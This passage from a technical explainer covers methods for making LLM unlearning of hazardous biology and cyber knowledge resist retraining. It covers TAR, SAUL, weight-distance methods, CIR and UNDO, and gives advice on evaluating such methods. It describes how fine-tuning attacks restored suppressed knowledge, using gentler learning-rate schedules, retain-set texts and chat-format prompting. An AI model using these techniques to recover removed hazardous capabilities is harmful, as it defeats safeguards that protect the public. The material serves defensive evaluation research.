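Qi and colleagues then looked at why some runs failed. The model's error jumped in the first few steps of retraining because the gradients were enormous, and they suspect that the resulting updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy to avoid similar behaviour. If the suspicion is right, an attacker only has to make smaller updates at first, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it again later. The attack became far more reliable, and switching to a widely used training program made it more reliable still.

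The same gentle attack also restored much of the biology score when the training texts all came from TAR's retain set, the material the model was never meant to forget. This is the strongest evidence that TAR left the knowledge in place, since those texts should not have contained it.

Some of the weakness was already visible in the original results. Fine-tuning through small adapters largely broke TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used them, and the headline figure was an average. If two attacks raise a score to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 28%, the average is 30.6%, which looks safe even though an attacker can choose one of the two that work. Twenty of the 28 attacks were also the same fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, so there were far fewer than 28 distinct attacks.

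Even without retraining, one of the released models could answer more WMDP questions than its score suggested. Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format, let the model write freely, and had GPT-4o or human readers identify its chosen answer. The first TAR biology model's score rose from about 25% to over 45%. A corrected second version did not have this problem, but it often responded with nonsense even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. Its MMLU score of 55.0% barely reflected these losses.

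### The reply

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They traced the chat-format problem to a retain set that contained much of the material TAR was supposed to remove, and they retrained the models after cleaning that set. They also confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the training texts. A bug in a common software library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one, so their tests had used orders that the model had already been trained against.

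After correcting this, they found that the model's error on hazardous text stayed high for 500 steps in all five orders they tried, but varied after that. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

This narrower claim may well be true. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results don't contradict it directly, and Che and colleagues' much shorter attacks recovered only 19% of TAR's lost score. But an attacker who has the weights can train for longer, and going from 500 steps to 1,000 only doubles a small amount of compute. The remaining claim is that TAR delays recovery while greatly reducing general ability. The retain-set result still counts against any claim that TAR removes the knowledge.

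### Forgetting that small changes don't undo

Sharpness-aware methods consider both an unlearned model's error and the error it would have after small changes to its weights. Suppose two unlearned versions of a model both do badly on articles about Velmora. The first has an error of 5, but a small change to its weights can reduce this to 1. The second has an error of 4, and no change of that size reduces it below 3.8. The first version scores better under ordinary unlearning because its error is higher, but the second scores better under a sharpness-aware method because its error stays high after such changes.

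Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply this idea to the forgetting part of the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell_{f}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_{r}(\theta)$$

In this formula, ℓ<sub>f</sub> is a forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and ℓ<sub>r</sub> is the usual retain loss. The nudge δ can be any change to the weights up to size ρ, and the method uses the one that best restores the forgotten knowledge. In practice, it estimates this nudge from the gradient, applies it temporarily, computes the weight update at that point, and then applies the update to the original weights.

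Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, use sharpness-aware losses for both forgetting and retaining, and add a rule for when to stop. Many methods go on pushing the model to forget until training ends, which can damage related knowledge for no benefit. SAUL has the developer choose a threshold α for the model's error on the forget texts, L<sub>f</sub>. After each step the program updates a number λ that sets how hard to push:

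$$\lambda^{+}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\mu(\alpha-\mathcal{L}_f)\big)$$

Let α be 4, μ be 0.1 and λ be 0.2. If the error is 3, λ rises to 0.3 and the program gives more weight to forgetting. If the error is 5, λ falls to 0.1, and another step at 5 brings it to zero. The program then trains only on the retain texts until the error drops below α.

Choi and colleagues compared SAUL with three other methods on Zephyr-7B, tuning each so that its average WMDP score was near 25%. The other three were Fan and Jia's method; BLUR, which gives forgetting priority and preserves other knowledge as far as that allows; and Sharp Min–Max, which steers training toward flat regions for the retain loss and sharp ones for forgetting.

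| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Sharp Min–Max | 26.0% | 26.0% | 53.5% |
| Fan and Jia's method | 26.2% | 26.2% | 41.4% |
| BLUR | 26.2% | 25.3% | 54.0% |
| SAUL | 26.8% | 25.1% | 54.2% |

All four methods score within the range expected from guessing on WMDP, but their scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, differ by almost 13 points. SAUL kept about 88% of the original model's MMLU score above chance, while Fan and Jia's method kept about half.

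The comparison is not entirely fair to Fan and Jia, because the designers of a competing method chose the settings. Choi and colleagues also caution that the methods differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't show that SAUL's stopping rule is responsible. Their experiments on TOFU provide better evidence. The full method scored 72.8 on a combined measure of remaining knowledge, compared with 66.0 without the sharpness-aware losses, 57.3 without the stopping rule, and 61.2 without either. The model thus scored lower with the sharpness-aware losses alone than with neither component, which fits the low MMLU score of Fan and Jia's method.

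None of the scores in the WMDP table comes from a retrained model, so the table doesn't measure durability. Sharp Min–Max is designed to find the kind of solution that Fan and Jia try to avoid, yet it has the same WMDP score. BLUR's results on TOFU are another reason for caution, because the model still answered 36% of the questions it was supposed to have forgotten.

The approach is also inherently limited because its nudges to the weights are small, while retraining can take hundreds of steps in a consistent direction and end up far outside the region those nudges covered. Choi and colleagues say that robustness to small changes in the weights does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

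### Moving the weights far away

If retraining moves an unlearned model's weights back towards the original model, a developer could try to make unlearning move them further away. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From Dormant to Deleted* on image classifiers, which are small enough to train again from scratch. They could therefore compare unlearned models with models trained from scratch, a control that most WMDP experiments lack, but their evidence concerns images, not hazardous knowledge.

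Siddiqui and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a tenth of the aeroplane pictures as the forget set. They chose unusual aeroplanes, because a model can recognise an ordinary one from having seen others like it. After unlearning, the models got about half of the forgotten pictures right, the same as a model trained from scratch without them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone. With many of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the model trained from scratch stayed at 50%. Since the retain set included none of the forgotten pictures, those unlearned models must have kept what they had learned from them.

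Two measurements predicted which methods would resist. The simpler one is the distance between the original weights θ<sub>0</sub> and the unlearned weights θ<sub>u</sub>:

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The other test blends the two sets of weights in different proportions and checks whether the blends still work. If they all do, there is an easy path from one model to the other. Siddiqui and colleagues designed new methods that train the model to move away from its starting weights while keeping its accuracy on the retained pictures. They report that these methods resist retraining much better than those that work only on outputs or activations. They also tried TAR as a second stage after several unlearning methods, but it added no resistance in this setting.

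However, distance alone can't show that knowledge has been removed. If a developer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, many weights change but the model computes exactly what it did before. A method that rewards distance could in principle increase it through similar changes that leave the knowledge intact. The correlation held for the methods Siddiqui and colleagues compared, but an evaluator who finds that a model's weights have moved far still needs to retrain the model and test whether the knowledge returns.

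### Leaving shared knowledge alone

Sondej and Yang (2025) almost reverse this advice in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, where they try to change only what is specific to the target.

When a model reads that Velmora holds its kite festival in March, most of its internal activity represents things that also appear in other text, such as months, festivals and English grammar. An unlearning method can make "March" less likely by damaging the model's general handling of months, but later training on almost any text that mentions months will repair that damage and restore the fact about the festival too. If the method breaks only the link between Velmora and March, training on text about other subjects shouldn't restore it. CIR therefore collapses the representations that the target fact shares with other material, so that they don't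 affect the weight updates.

This would explain why harmless texts can restore hazardous knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues found with RMU. It would also explain why such methods do less damage to the rest of the model. Sondej and Yang also observe that the probability that a model writes a harmful answer can keep falling after its multiple-choice score has reached chance, without the unlearning becoming any more robust. Making unlearning more robust therefore requires a better method rather than a longer run of a weak one.

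Sondej and Yang's precise changes and Siddiqui and colleagues' large ones do not necessarily conflict. A large distance might just mean that a method did more than switch off a few outputs, and a small change in the right place might achieve the same. Someone could settle this by applying both kinds of method to one language model and comparing distance with recovery under the same attacks.

### Distilling into a partly random copy

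In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a teacher model. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) uses it to train a student without the knowledge that was suppressed in the teacher.

UNDO first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an existing unlearning method. It then copies the suppressed model, corrupts all of the copy's weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. Suppose the suppressed model still has "March" somewhere in its weights but never outputs it. The noise damages the knowledge the copy inherited, and the suppressed model's outputs do not contain the answer, so the copy relearns English, arithmetic and facts about other festivals, but not that answer.

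In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues started from a model suppressed with MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues had found easy to reverse. They compared UNDO with a sharpness-aware method, with RepNoise, and with UNDIAL, which also uses distillation but doesn't corrupt the weights. They measured each model's performance on retained material and its resistance to relearning, and UNDO held up better at every attack strength they tried. UNDO's designers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that the noise matters and that searching for flat regions alone gives weaker protection.

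The protection depends on both the noise and the teacher. If too little noise is added, the student may inherit some of the suppressed knowledge through its copied weights. It may also learn the knowledge from the teacher's outputs if the teacher suppresses it badly. For example, if the teacher gives "March" a slightly higher probability than the other months, the student will tend to do the same.

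The other drawback, Lee and colleagues say, is that distillation takes considerably more compute than unlearning by fine-tuning, though a developer who already plans to distil a model can add an unlearning step beforehand with little extra compute. Of the approaches here, distillation is the closest to training a new model. There is also the clearest reason to expect it to remove knowledge and not just block access to it, because it destroys part of what the weights held and rebuilds only what the unlearned model's outputs show.

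### Judging a new claim

TAR's history suggests that the most important question about any new method said to survive retraining is who tested it. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR much more widely than was usual at the time, but still missed weaknesses that a second group found using the released models. Designers also tend to defend against the attacks they know about. An early version of TAR failed when it was fine-tuned on harmless text and then on hazardous text, with biology scores averaging 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added that sequence to the attacks rehearsed in training, the average under the same attacks fell to 29.7%. This is a real improvement, but once TAR had been trained against those attacks, they were a weaker test of how it would hold up against unfamiliar ones.

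Outside testers should study how a method works and design an attack against it, as Qi and colleagues did when they noticed the jump in error. Shared tools make routine testing easier. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and test procedures for open-weight models, including both harmless and malicious fine-tuning. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout retraining, whereas most evaluations measure it only at the start and end, and reports failures in several existing defences.

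Testers should also vary the random seed, the training program, the learning-rate schedule, the retraining texts and the question format. A single failed attack is weak evidence that a method resists retraining, because the same attack can succeed with the texts in a different order. Testers should report the number of runs and both the strongest and the average result.

A claim that a model resists retraining should also state how much retraining it was tested against. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. "Resists 500 steps" is less informative, because a step can involve a few passages or thousands. If each step uses 64 passages of 500 tokens, 500 steps come to 16 million tokens, or about 0.0001% of the more than 15 trillion on which Meta says it trained Llama 3. The filtered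 models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on about 0.06% of their original training text, a share several hundred times larger. Stating the amount as a share of the training text makes it easier to see how small most of these tests are.

Finally, the model must still be able to learn other things. Tamirisa and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a TAR model on economics. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. That is encouraging, but their learning rate was a tenth of the one used in the attacks that Qi and colleagues reran, so the result doesn't show what would happen at the higher rate. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that honest users could end up with a poor model if their data includes unlearned material.

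A stricter check would train the original and unlearned models on harmless invented facts, using the same settings as the attack. Suppose the original model learns 90 out of 100 facts. If the unlearned model learns 85, a WMDP score that stays low under similar training is worth taking seriously. If it learns only 12, it has become hard to teach anything, and its low score after an attack is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge in particular was removed.
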